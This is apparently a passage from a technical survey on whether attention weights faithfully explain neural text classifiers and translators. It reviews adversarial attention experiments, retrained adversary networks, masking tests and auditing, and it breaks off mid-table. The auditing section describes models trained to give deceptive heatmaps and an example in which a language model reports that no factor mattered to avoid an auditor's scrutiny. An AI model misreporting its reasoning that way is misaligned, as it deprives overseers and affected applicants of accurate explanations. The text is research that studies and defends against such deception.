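A translation network picks each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so its output ought to be harder to preserve when its attention is changed than the output of a classifier with two labels. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on a recurrent network that translates German into English. In one sentence, the network put most of its attention on "verfügbar" when producing "accessible". When they took all the weight off "verfügbar" and put most of it on "alle" ("everyone"), the network still produced "accessible".

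They altered the weights for one output word at a time and restored them before the next, so that no change could spread through the sentence. Then they checked whether the network's choice of word stayed the same. They grouped punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker with function words, such as "the" and "of", and counted these separately from content words, such as "world".

| Weights supplied to the network | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
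|---|---|---|
| Original weights, shuffled so that a different position is on top | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights on all positions | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed, the rest rescaled | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| No attention at all | 9% | 0% |
| Only the position with the largest weight | 71% | 83% |
| Largest weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |

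About two thirds of the output was function words, so at least one of the three contradictory patterns left the output unchanged for a little over half of all words. Moradi and colleagues point out that this is a lower bound, since they tried only three patterns and did not search for the best one. They conclude that attention weights can't reliably explain what a translation network does.

Their figures for content words suggest a more favourable view of attention. The network still produced 83% of its content words with only the most heavily weighted German position, and 15% without that position. For most content words, then, the top weight marked a position that the network needed and that was nearly enough by itself. The content words it still produced without that position were often ones that the preceding English makes likely. It produced "course" in 87% of cases, probably because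 the word tends to follow "of", and "states" in 73%. It also produced the marker that ends a sentence in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that translation networks keep track of sentence length in other parts of the network, and they warn engineers not to use attention to find out why a translation stopped too early.

### Why substitutes are plentiful

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The weights for an average IMDb review can move in 177 free directions because the changes $\delta_t$ to the weights have to satisfy only two equations, in which $s_t$ is the position score:

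$$\sum_t \delta_t = 0, \qquad \sum_t \delta_t s_t = 0$$

A text with $T$ positions therefore has $T-2$ free directions, or 17 for an average SST sentence and 1,856 for an average Diabetes summary. With $C$ labels instead of two, the output fixes $C-1$ numbers and leaves $T-C$ free directions.

The count guarantees only that the weights can move a little. A substitute that looks completely different has to put its weight on words that got little in the original pattern, and the weighted average of those words' position scores must equal the original total. This is possible only if the total lies between their lowest and highest scores. That is why every substitute for "brilliant cast, slow start" must keep some weight on "brilliant", despite the two free directions. Positive Diabetes cases are probably similar. If the only high scores in a discharge summary belong to two or three words that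 name the disease, no weighting of the other 1,855 or so words can match the total.

Comparing the number of weights with the number of outputs doesn't explain Serrano and Smith's results either. A Yahoo Answers question has about six sentences and ten possible labels. Six weights can satisfy ten equations only by coincidence, so no second set of weights should reproduce all ten probabilities. Yet removing the largest weight left the label unchanged in about 91% of cases. The label stays the same as long as its probability remains the highest of the ten, and the evidence for it must have been available in more than one sentence vector.

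Recurrent encoders spread evidence in this way. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured how similar the hidden states within a text are. They averaged the cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In ordinary LSTM classifiers, this average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. For IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. Hidden states this similar lie in a narrow cone, as does every weighted average of them, so even very different weights can produce similar averages.

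Mohankumar and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on similar hidden states. For IMDb, the similarity measure fell from 0.69 to 0.08, accuracy fell by one percentage point, and the outputs became sensitive to shuffled weights. This is good evidence that ordinary classifiers tolerate altered attention largely because of their encoders, not because of attention itself. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because hidden states that are nearly parallel may still differ in the one direction that the output depends on. The ordinary LSTM for Diabetes had a similarity of 0.61, well within the usual range, but Jain and Wallace found it hard to alter attention in the positive Diabetes cases without changing the output.

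*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that nearly all of these experiments used classifiers. The counting argument also applies to transformers, however, and Brunner and colleagues worked it out for a single attention head. In BERT, 64 numbers determine a head's output at each position. Keeping them all unchanged imposes 64 equations on the attention weights, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. In a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), this leaves at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can change, for every position in every head. Changes in these directions don't alter the head's output, so no later layer can respond to them. Brunner and colleagues found no such freedom in BERT for texts shorter than 64 tokens.

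Brunner and colleagues also proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output, and called the remainder *effective attention*. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at the marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappears in effective attention. Effective attention can include negative numbers, so its values are no longer shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a different projection that yields non-negative weights summing to one, with a unique set for each output. Both methods try to derive unique weights because different raw weights can produce the same output.

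### Weights that the network would not have produced

Jain and Wallace concede that the network's own attention component may be unlikely to produce their substitute weights, but they did not measure how unlikely. The component applies the same learned function to the hidden state at every position, so two positions with nearly identical hidden states receive nearly identical weights. A substitute can put 0.9 on one of them and nothing on the other. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) includes this restriction in the definition, counting an alternative set of weights only if the head's own computation could have produced it. Brunner and colleagues required only that the alternative weights be non-negative and sum to one.

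How much this matters depends on what comes after attention. In the small classifier, only a single multiplication and a squashing function follow. The position scores are the same whatever the weights, so the network processes an unfamiliar average exactly as it does a familiar one. The translation network, by contrast, feeds its average into a decoder that learned to work with the averages it received in training. When Moradi and colleagues removed all attention, the decoder received a vector of zeros, which it had never received before, and this may explain some of the lost content words. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to avoid a similar problem, because the average would otherwise have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurs in training.

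In transformers, many more layers follow the altered attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that the effect of altering a component depends on that component and how the rest of the system reacts. It cites research on zebra finches as a comparison: briefly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. In language models, later components can partly make up for attention heads that a researcher has removed. The output may therefore stay the same even if the removed head had contributed to it. This can't happen in Jain and Wallace's classifier, where no later layer could compensate.

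*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, proposes two conditions for a faithful explanation. It must correctly predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and only interventions of a kind that the model's training covered may be used. They built a language model, Steerling-8B, on this principle. They trained it to fill in masked words, so a researcher who masks a word to test its importance gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

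The proposal concerns input words and internal concepts, not attention weights. If it were applied to attention, all three experiments from 2019 would fail its standard, because nobody had trained those networks to work with overwritten weights. That standard seems too strict for the small classifier, whose response to any set of weights is simple arithmetic. It is more reasonable for deep networks, but a network trained to cope with altered attention is a different network, and the training may make it rely less on attention. Testing it would then teach us little about networks trained in the ordinary way.

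Grimsley and colleagues deny that anyone can intervene on attention surgically. They also say that altering selected weights doesn't change the output smoothly, especially when a model chooses between labels. A label can jump, but the probability behind it changes smoothly with the weights. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a network's computation as a causal graph, in which an intervention replaces the function that computes one quantity with a constant and leaves every other function as it was. Overwriting attention weights, as the 2019 experiments did, meets this definition of a surgical intervention.

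### A separate substitute for every text

Wiegreffe and Pinter find two further faults in the search for adversarial attention. First, Jain and Wallace detach the attention weights from the component that computes them. That component was trained together with the rest of the network, and Wiegreffe and Pinter think this joint training was the reason to expect that attention might explain anything. Second, the search starts afresh for every text, so the altered weights don't have to follow any pattern that carries over from one text to the next. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by Tom and Peter Finch", such a search moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, and the score stayed above 0.998.

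Whether these are faults depends on the claim. One substitute attention pattern that gives the same output is enough to show that the original wasn't necessary for that text, wherever the substitute came from. The experiments show this for a large share of texts, because the stage after attention gives the same output for many different patterns. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) presents the experiments only as evidence that an observed pattern may be neither necessary nor the only valid explanation.

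Jain and Wallace also treat the substitutes as equally plausible explanations of the prediction, and for that claim it does matter where the weights came from. The network produced the original heatmap with a rule it applies to every text. Finding a substitute for each text separately doesn't show that another rule could produce suitable substitutes for all of them. To show that, a single network would have to learn to attend to different words across all the texts while making the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to do this, and concluded from the comparison that the text-by-text search had considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated.

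## Models retrained to attend elsewhere, and what they show about ordinary ones

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained three kinds of network, all with the LSTM design that Jain and Wallace had used. The first kind had fixed, equal attention weights. The second differed only in the random numbers from which training began. The third learned to attend to different words than the *base model*, an ordinarily trained network, did.

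### Equal weights and different starting points

A network with uniform attention gives every hidden state the same weight, both in training and in use, so it learns its task without learning where to attend. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared uniform with learned attention using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a classifier finds more of the positive cases and raises fewer false alarms. Uniform attention lowered the score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. The drop was larger on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879) and larger still on the hospital records, at 0.938 to 0.899 for Anemia and 0.775 to 0.706 for Diabetes. They reasoned that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so they left the two news datasets out of their later tests.

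This comparison shows whether a task requires learned attention, but a network that has learned where to attend may still depend on it even if another network can do the same task without it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained similar networks with ordinary attention and replaced the weights with uniform ones only after training. F1 fell by 0.023 on AG News, 0.098 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.10 on IMDb and 0.216 on Anemia. Across the datasets, the loss was roughly three to twelve times what Wiegreffe and Pinter had found after retraining. On Diabetes, F1 fell to zero. Networks trained with learned attention come to rely on it, even for tasks that a network trained without it can do another way. The small loss on the news datasets after retraining with uniform attention is therefore not evidence that the ordinary networks made no use of their learned attention.

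Training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed can produce a different network that is about as accurate. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks with different seeds to see how far attention varies for this reason alone. On SST, the heatmaps stayed close to those of the base model. For negative Diabetes summaries, they already differed widely, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace's search could find distant substitutes for the same texts. A doctor who wanted to know which words suggest that a patient does *not* have diabetes would get different answers from different networks. Those answers would not be facts about the task, though each might still be correct about the network that gave it.

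### A network trained to imitate another

The *trained adversary* is a network that learns to give the same outputs as the base model while attending to different words. For each text, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ stands for the adversary and $b$ for the base model. The TVD term penalises the adversary for departing from the base model's output. The KL term rewards it for putting weight where the base model put little. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. At $\lambda = 0.0008$, for example, an increase of 5 in the KL divergence makes up for a change of 0.004 in the output probability. The loss doesn't include the correct labels, so the adversary gets its accuracy by copying the base model.

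Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries with many values of $\lambda$. The next-to-last column of the table shows the ones they selected for the highest F1 on the test texts, among those with an average JSD of at least 0.4. Because they used the test texts to select these adversaries, the small gains over the base model are not evidence that the adversaries perform better.

| Dataset | Base model: F1 | Uniform attention: F1 | Adversary with λ = 0: JSD | Adversary with JSD above 0.4: F1 (JSD) | Most distant adversary: F1 (JSD) |
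|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.098 | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.643 (0.693) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.056 | 0.942 (0.481) | 0.872 (0.693) |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.906 (0.405) | 0.885 (0.691) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.075 | 0.823 (0.514) | 0.811 (0.653) |

When $\lambda$ is zero, the adversary isn't rewarded for attending to different words, and its heatmaps resembled the base model's. Raising $\lambda$ somewhat brought the average JSD above 0.4 while F1 barely changed. Swapping the weights of "brilliant" and "superb" in the constructed review gave a similar JSD of 0.42. Pushing the adversary as far as possible from the base model did lower accuracy. On every dataset except IMDb, the most distant adversary scored below the network with uniform attention, which has no learned attention weights.

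Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted each adversary's average TVD against its average JSD. According to their talk slides, the curve supports using attention as a faithful explanation if the outputs change quickly as attention moves away from the base model's, because attention is then hard to manipulate, but not if they change slowly. On IMDb, the outputs changed slowly at first. Raising the JSD from 0.043 to 0.405 added only 0.003 to the TVD, the next 0.21 added 0.008, and the final 0.08 added 0.016.

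Most of the curves have this shape, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that it supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They disagree with Jain and Wallace about how easy it is. The text-by-text search produced heatmaps further from the originals, with smaller changes in output, than any of the trained networks did. In the review that praises Tom and Peter Finch, the search moved all the weight to one word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

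Two results depart from the pattern. For positive Diabetes summaries, which Jain and Wallace had also found hard to manipulate, the outputs began to change early. On SST, attention could change greatly with little effect on the outputs. The JSD rose above 0.6 while the TVD stayed near 0.037, compared with 0.032 for an adversary under no pressure to attend elsewhere. Uniform attention, though not designed as an adversary, achieved a better combination of distant attention and similar outputs than the trained adversaries did.

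Later papers have overstated how favourable these results are to attention. Tutek and Šnajder write that networks seldom learn such attention even when trained to. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, write that Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention cannot be changed significantly without affecting performance. But for each of the four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary with a JSD above 0.4 whose F1 was no more than 0.008 below the base model's.

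There is better evidence that models are hard to retrain to attend elsewhere on other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations* tried the same training on question answering and on pairs of sentences like those in SNLI, and *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that it did not produce different attention. Jain and Wallace's search had found very different substitute attention weights for questions such as where Sandra is, so many substitutes can exist for single texts in a task even when this training fails to change a whole network's attention. Another training method might still succeed.

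### Networks that are harder to imitate

Tutek and Šnajder suspected that attention is easy to manipulate because nothing in a classifier's training keeps a hidden state close to its own word. They took ordinary classifiers and computed the output from one hidden state at a time, as if it had all the attention. The average probability of the predicted label was still 0.887 on AG News and 0.712 on SST. In one SST sentence, most words gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. If every hidden state gave the same score, the attention weights would make no difference to the output, and this sentence is close to that case.

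They then tried several ways of tying hidden states to words. One penalised the squared distance between each hidden state and the vector of its word during training. In another, the network was also trained to predict masked words, which made up about 15% of each text. The distance penalty lowered the single-word probability on AG News from 0.887 to 0.615. On IMDb it lowered F1 by only 0.012, but replacing the attention weights with uniform ones then lowered F1 by 0.56, compared with 0.10 without the penalty.

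Tutek and Šnajder also trained adversaries to imitate the network that predicts masked words. For the same difference in attention, these adversaries' outputs differed more from the original network's than they did when the original was an ordinary network, except at one outlying point on Diabetes. How easily a second network can attend elsewhere therefore depends on the encoder as well as the task. Mohankumar and colleagues' results also suggest this, since penalizing similar hidden states made outputs sensitive to changes in attention.

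Tutek and Šnajder draw few conclusions from the imitation test itself. An adversary that copies a network's outputs also copies its mistakes, which probably pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and similar attention. This would help explain why the heatmaps of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries looked so much like the original model's when $\lambda$ was zero. A high JSD also doesn't show whether an adversary has moved its attention to another word that supports the prediction, such as "superb" instead of "brilliant", or to an irrelevant one.

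They call their method "by no means foolproof", because a single bad explanation could have consequences if someone bases a decision on it. A preliminary experiment is another reason for caution. As they added LSTM layers to ordinary networks, the performance lost by using uniform weights on IMDb fell from 0.10 with one layer to 0.031 with two and 0.012 with three. Deeper recurrent networks may therefore depend less on their exact attention weights than results from single-layer classifiers suggest.

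### What a retrained network can prove

The trained adversary and the base model give nearly the same outputs but have different attention heatmaps. To conclude from this that attention is unfaithful, we also need what Jacovi and Goldberg call the *model assumption*, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a faithful method would have to explain both models in the same way.

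It is doubtful that two models with the same outputs must have the same explanation. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different procedures, and a correct description of one would be wrong for the other. Similarly, if the base model attends to "brilliant" and the retrained model to "superb", each model's attention heatmap can still describe that model correctly.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, found direct evidence that one label can rest on different words. They built a classifier in which one part selects about 20% of the words in a film review and the other assigns a label using only those words, so the researchers know which words it could have used. They then replaced up to 10% of the words in each SST review with near-synonyms, looking for replacements that changed the selection but not the label. For 31.8% of the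 reviews, they found replacements that made the classifier select entirely different words, even when they counted synonyms as the same word. With up to 20% of the words replaced, the figure was 50.5%. An explanation that stayed the same in these cases would have been wrong. Ju and colleagues point out that agreement on a label is a weak constraint on reasoning, since even random guesses agree half the time when there are two labels. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries also had to match probabilities, which is a stricter constraint but still only a single number per input.

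Madsen and colleagues raise another objection to the inference, that researchers who change the training objective are no longer studying the standard network whose attention was in question. They therefore accept the trained adversary as a criticism of Jain and Wallace's search, but not as a test of whether ordinary attention is faithful.

They are right that the experiment's frequencies apply only to networks trained to attend elsewhere. But a retrained network can still refute a general claim. Some researchers had called attention inherently interpretable, as if a network's design guaranteed that it relies on the words with large weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that models can learn to rely on words they appear to ignore, and that their heatmaps mislead people. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee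 that a network relies on the words it attends to. If an ordinary network does, that is a result of its training, and researchers have to measure how often it happens.

Similarly, someone can wind back a car's odometer, so its reading need not match the distance driven. A buyer therefore has reason to ask about the car's history. An odometer that nobody has touched can also be faulty, but the fact that odometers can be wound back is no reason to doubt it.

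### Attention that ordinary training misplaces

Ordinary training can put attention in the wrong place without anyone intending it. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) measured this using tasks where the correct place to attend was known. Each input was a mosaic of nine segments, only one of which determined the label. The network gave each segment an attention weight and classified their weighted average. Its training data included the labels but not the location of the relevant segment.

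In a small artificial version with three labels, the network classified every mosaic correctly but gave the relevant segment the largest weight only about 67% of the time. It attended to the right segment for two of the labels, but for the third it usually gave more weight to an irrelevant segment, and the classifying part learned to treat the resulting average as a sign of that label. A simple network could have attended correctly every time with no loss of accuracy, but training didn't produce one. Pandey and colleagues found two other ways a network can classify accurately while its attention is misplaced. In one, the part that assigns weights is too simple to pick out the right segment, and the classifying part compensates. In the other, the classifying part is powerful enough to learn the labels from a nearly uniform average, after which training does little to improve the weights.

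They also made mosaics from small photographs. Each had one picture of a car, plane or bird among eight pictures of other things, and the network had to say which of the three it contained. The network was right 95% of the time and gave the relevant picture the largest weight 80% of the time. Replacing softmax with sparsemax, a function that can set weights to exactly zero, raised the second figure to 91% with no loss of accuracy. Although nobody had tampered with the original network, its attention would have led a reader to the wrong picture in one mosaic out of five.

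Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, describe a different failure, in which the pattern of attention weights itself encodes the prediction. For example, a network could attend to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, and later parts of the network could then classify the review from the position of the attention alone. To test whether training produces anything like this, they trained a network that computed its attention from a whole IMDb review but could put weight only on the first five words and four extra tokens, A, B, C and D. These tokens were the same for every review, so they contained no information about any particular one.

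In networks that simply summed the weighted vectors, A received 68% of the weight in positive reviews, and B, C and D together received 93% in negative ones. The attention component had in effect classified the review and passed on the result through which tokens it weighted. An observer could predict the verdict well from these heatmaps without learning which words in the review had led to it. Bai and colleagues built the experiment to expose this shortcut, and the first five words of a review often reveal little about its verdict, so the percentages don't show how ordinary classifiers behave. But they trained the networks in the ordinary way, without rewarding them for hiding anything.

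In transformers, some attention to irrelevant tokens may be unavoidable. The weights have to sum to one even when a position has nothing relevant to attend to, and the excess weight tends to collect on a few tokens, usually at the start of the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reviews research on these "attention sinks". *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax attention model that solves a particular trigger-dependent task must develop a sink, however it is trained. A large weight on a sink token does not mean the token contains evidence.

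Even so, ordinary attention is not arbitrary. Pandey and colleagues also examined a network that writes captions for photographs and had never received information about where objects are. When it produced a word such as "dog", they compared its attention with the box that a person had drawn around the dog. The average cosine between the two was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.24 for randomly chosen patches.

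### Debugging and auditing

Whether possible tampering matters depends on who trained the network and who is reading the heatmap. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context, the people who provide an explanation and those who receive it want the same thing, as when developers debug their own model or a company works with doctors on a system to detect skin cancer. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict. If a bank must explain why it refused a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank has a reason to give one that is hard to challenge.

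An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose people use heatmaps to decide whether a network relied on a certain word. In ordinary networks they are right 70% of the time, and in networks that someone has trained to mislead them, 5%. If the probability of tampering is $p$, the reliability of the reading is

$$r = 0.70\,(1-p) + 0.05\,p$$

A developer who trained the network herself might put the chance of tampering at 1%, perhaps because a colleague could have changed the training code. The reliability is then 69%. For an auditor who puts the chance at 50%, the reliability is 37.5%. If yes and no are equally common answers, the heatmap becomes no better than a coin toss when the chance of tampering reaches about 31%.

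The developer and the auditor can justifiably trust the same heatmap to different degrees. For the developer, tampering lowers the reliability by less than one percentage point, while ordinary errors lower it by 30. She would do better to find out how often ordinary attention misleads her than to worry about adversaries. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models, despite the debate about whether the weights show causes. That is reasonable if they treat a heatmap as a lead and check it by changing the input. A developer who downloads a network someone else trained has less reason to trust its heatmaps, because she doesn't know its training objective.

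The auditor's average also combines two results that deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose a company says that its hiring model doesn't use applicants' gender. The company would want to show a heatmap with almost no weight on "she" whether or not the claim is true. A heatmap with a large weight on "she" deserves more trust, because a company trying to hide its model's use of gender is unlikely to have arranged it.

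*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyzes a related problem in language models that report which factors influenced a decision. Suppose an auditor has time to check only some factors and concentrates on those the model reports as important. In the paper's hiring example, a model that responds rationally to this rule reports that no factor mattered, because reporting any factor as important would draw scrutiny. Similarly, an auditor who investigates only heavily weighted words would give a company a reason to keep the attention weights on suspicious words low.

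A company with a stake in the explanation can influence it without a special training objective. Bordt and colleagues discuss explanations that a separate algorithm computes after a decision, such as scores for how much each fact about an applicant contributed. On a dataset of loan applicants, they found more than 100 different explanations per person of the form "you would have received the loan if...". Two models that agreed on 94% of predictions about the progress of diabetes could give different explanations for the same prediction. A company can choose the algorithm, its settings and the model, and each choice may be defensible. It could make a similar choice with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's eight seeds gave widely different heatmaps for negative Diabetes summaries, so a company could train eight networks in the ordinary way and show the auditor the one with the most agreeable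 heatmaps.

Access to the company's code may not expose this kind of selection. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a provider who secretly keeps sex and marital status out of its explanations. The auditor can detect this because the disclosed rule is specific enough to show that the explanations are not the best available. In another example she cannot, because the provider discloses a different, respectable rule that fits the explanations in every case she checks. *ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, to make explanations more usable when companies keep their models secret. For attention, a proof that a heatmap came from the company's network would rule out a forged picture, but not a network trained to produce misleading heatmaps,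 since those also come from the network itself.

Bordt and colleagues advise auditors to test the decisions directly. Checking an explanation against the model requires submitting inputs to it, and an auditor with that access could look for discrimination without the explanation. For the hiring model, the auditor could change "she" to "he" in a set of applications and compare the results. A company that knows which inputs the auditor will submit can also adapt its outputs to them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) therefore hides the auditor's inputs within a larger set of candidates. A dishonest company then has to change its outputs for a sizeable share of that set to be likely to pass, which makes the manipulation easier to detect. The guarantee depends on how well the candidates represent the cases the model handles in practice.

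### Tampering with other importance measures

Defenders of attention can reply that if the possibility of tampering disqualified attention, it would disqualify nearly every alternative, because people can manipulate other importance measures too. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) retrained image classifiers to change the heatmaps that three common methods produced for them, including one based on gradients. Accuracy fell by only about one or two percentage points, and retraining a classifier to fool one method often fooled the others as well. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) kept the networks unchanged and made imperceptible changes to the pictures, which could alter many methods' heatmaps almost arbitrarily without changing the network's output. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail if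 one counterexample is enough to reject it.

This reply refutes the claim that attention in an untampered network is uninformative because someone could have tampered with it. People who rely on a heatmap still need some reason to believe that nobody trained the network to mislead them. The same is true of gradients and other importance measures, but that is no reason to drop the precaution.

Methods also differ in how easy they are to manipulate. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) tested several on image classifiers trained to have meaningless gradients without losing accuracy. The gradient-based heatmaps became much worse, while those from the paper's own method changed relatively little. Researchers can therefore compare methods by how much accuracy a model must lose before its explanations can be manipulated, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's curves do for attention, although the amount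 would vary by task.

The means of detection also differ. Ju and colleagues describe an attack on methods that delete or change words and watch the output. The attacker adds a component that recognises altered inputs and sends them to a different model, so the method explains a model that plays no part in real decisions. They argue that the attack fails once people know how the model is built, because the extra component is visible. A trained adversary has the same design as its base model and differs only in its learned weights, so an auditor who reads the code that runs it will find nothing unusual. To detect it, she would need the training code and records, or would have to test which words the network depends on.

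## Whether ordinary attention marks the words a model depends on

Researchers can test which words a network depends on without altering its attention. They change the input and check whether the words that get heavy attention are the ones that matter to the output. These tests are most directly relevant to networks that nobody has tampered with.

### Agreement with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other importance measures. For the first, leave-one-out deletion, they removed one word at a time and recorded the TVD between the new output and the old one. The second was a gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change to a word's input would change the output. They computed it with the attention weights held fixed. They then compared each measure's ranking of the words with attention's, using Kendall's τ:

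$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{T(T-1)/2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, $C$ is the number of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives averages for the recurrent networks and for the classifier without recurrence. Where two values appear, there is one for each of the two labels the network can predict.

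| Dataset | Recurrent: attention and gradient | Recurrent: attention and deletion | Without recurrence: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| SST | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
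| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For 20 Newsgroups, the recurrent network's attention and gradients agree on only 54 to 57% of pairs. Without recurrence, they agree on about 83%.

Some arithmetic explains the contrast. Suppose each hidden state depends only on its own word, as in the constructed film reviews, and let $S$ be the weighted total of the position scores. Deleting the word at position $t$ removes its share and scales up the other weights, so the total changes by

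$$\Delta S = \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(S - s_t)$$

A word's attention weight is a multiplying factor in how much the output changes when the word is deleted, so deleting a word with zero weight has no effect. In "brilliant, superb, slow start", the weights are 0.6, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the four deletions change the output by 0.362, 0, 0.028 and 0.034, which is the same ranking. The weight is also a factor in the gradient. In a recurrent network, however, a word can affect the output by several routes, and its own weight controls only one of them. Much of the disagreement between attention and these measures therefore comes from the recurrent encoder, as Jain and Wallace suspected.

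A low correlation is harder to interpret, because the other two measures, word deletion and gradients, have faults too. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting one changes nothing, so that word wrongly appears useless. Gradients can shrink almost to zero when a network is already confident. Jain and Wallace's gradients also leave out any influence a word has on where the network attends.

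The standard measures of word importance also disagree with each other. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four of them to one sentence from SST. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, and two others gave it the lowest. A developer who wanted to know whether the network had learned to associate that name with good reviews could find support for either answer.

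Jain and Wallace say that neither gradients nor deletion should count as ground truth. Madsen and colleagues go further and argue that we can learn nothing about attention's faithfulness from a correlation, high or low, with measures whose own faithfulness is unknown. That seems slightly too strong, because on every task but SNLI, gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably more than either agreed with attention. But both are computed one word at a time, so they may agree partly because they miss the same things.

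Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words equally. An IMDb review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs, and most of them probably involve words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace reply that noise from these pairs should lower the agreement between gradients and deletion just as much. They leave open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures about the few most important words.

### Masking words and retraining

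ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an importance measure without comparing it with another measure. Sara Hooker and colleagues devised it for image classifiers, and Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text. They mask the 10% of words in each text that the measure ranks highest, train a new network on the masked texts, and record how well it performs. They repeat this with 20%, 30% and so on. If the measure finds words that matter, performance should fall faster than when they mask words at random. Because each network is trained on masked texts, a drop in performance isn't simply due to unfamiliar input.

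The method can fail when evidence is duplicated. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a network might rely on "great" alone, and a faithful measure would rank "great" high and "liked" low. Once the researchers mask "great", the retrained network can predict the sentiment from "liked" and perform as well as before, so the faithful measure looks no better than a random one.

Madsen and colleagues' version, Recursive ROAR, computes a new ranking from each retrained network. The second network depends on "liked", so a faithful measure now ranks that word high, and it is masked in the next round too. They tested the method on an artificial task with 16 input features, four of which carried the same useful information. Unlike ordinary ROAR, Recursive ROAR matched the results of removing features in the correct order.

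To summarise each curve, they take the area between it and the curve for random masking. They express it as a percentage of the area a measure would get if performance dropped immediately to its level with every word masked. A score of zero means the measure did no better than random masking. The comparison includes integrated gradients, a method meant to deal with gradients that vanish when the network is confident. It averages the gradient at $m$ points between an uninformative input $b$ and the real input $x$:

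$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x - b) \odot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla f\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. These are the scores for the recurrent classifier, averaged over five training runs:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
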